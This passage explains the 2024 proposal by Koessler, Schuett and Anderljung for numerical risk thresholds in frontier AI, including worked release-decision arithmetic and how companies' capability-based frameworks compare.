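### The proposal for numerical risk thresholds

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more exact approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold sets an explicit limit on risk. For example, it might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Aviation has long used such thresholds. Under US guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

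Koessler and her co-authors considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm and not about what a model can do. They also considered them much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommended three steps:

1. Companies define risk thresholds.
2. They use these to help set capability thresholds.
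3. They rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, since a company has less legitimacy to decide how much danger the public should accept.

The first two steps would determine how sure a developer must be that a model is below a capability threshold. The capability threshold only defines what "hazardous" means. Suppose a risk threshold lets a release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a disaster. If a model past the capability threshold would add 1 point and a model below it would add nothing, the developer may release a new model only if the probability that it is past the capability threshold is at most 10%. Without the risk threshold, people who agree on the capability threshold can still disagree about whether 10% is low enough.

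A risk threshold differs from the Bayes criterion because it ignores the benefits of a release. In the running example, a limit of 1 unit on the expected harm permits release at priors up to 1%, about the same as the Bayes threshold. If withholding an acceptable model caused a loss of 10 units instead of 1, the Bayes threshold would rise to 9.1%, while the risk threshold would still permit release only up to 1%. This is a disadvantage when a model has great benefits, but a fixed limit also prevents a developer from justifying a danger, however large, by claiming that the benefits are larger.

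Companies adopted the third step and mostly left out the first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, shortly before the proposal appeared, sixteen of them had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described above define those thresholds by capabilities, and none includes a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's Code allows but does not require developers to use risk estimates in their tiers.

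The reluctance is understandable because experts' estimates of the same yearly risk can differ by a factor of 200. A company that published a limit of 0.1% could claim to meet it by choosing the estimates it preferred. But leaving out a numerical limit does not remove the disagreement. Anthropic now asks developers for strong arguments instead of fixed tests, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It proposes that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.
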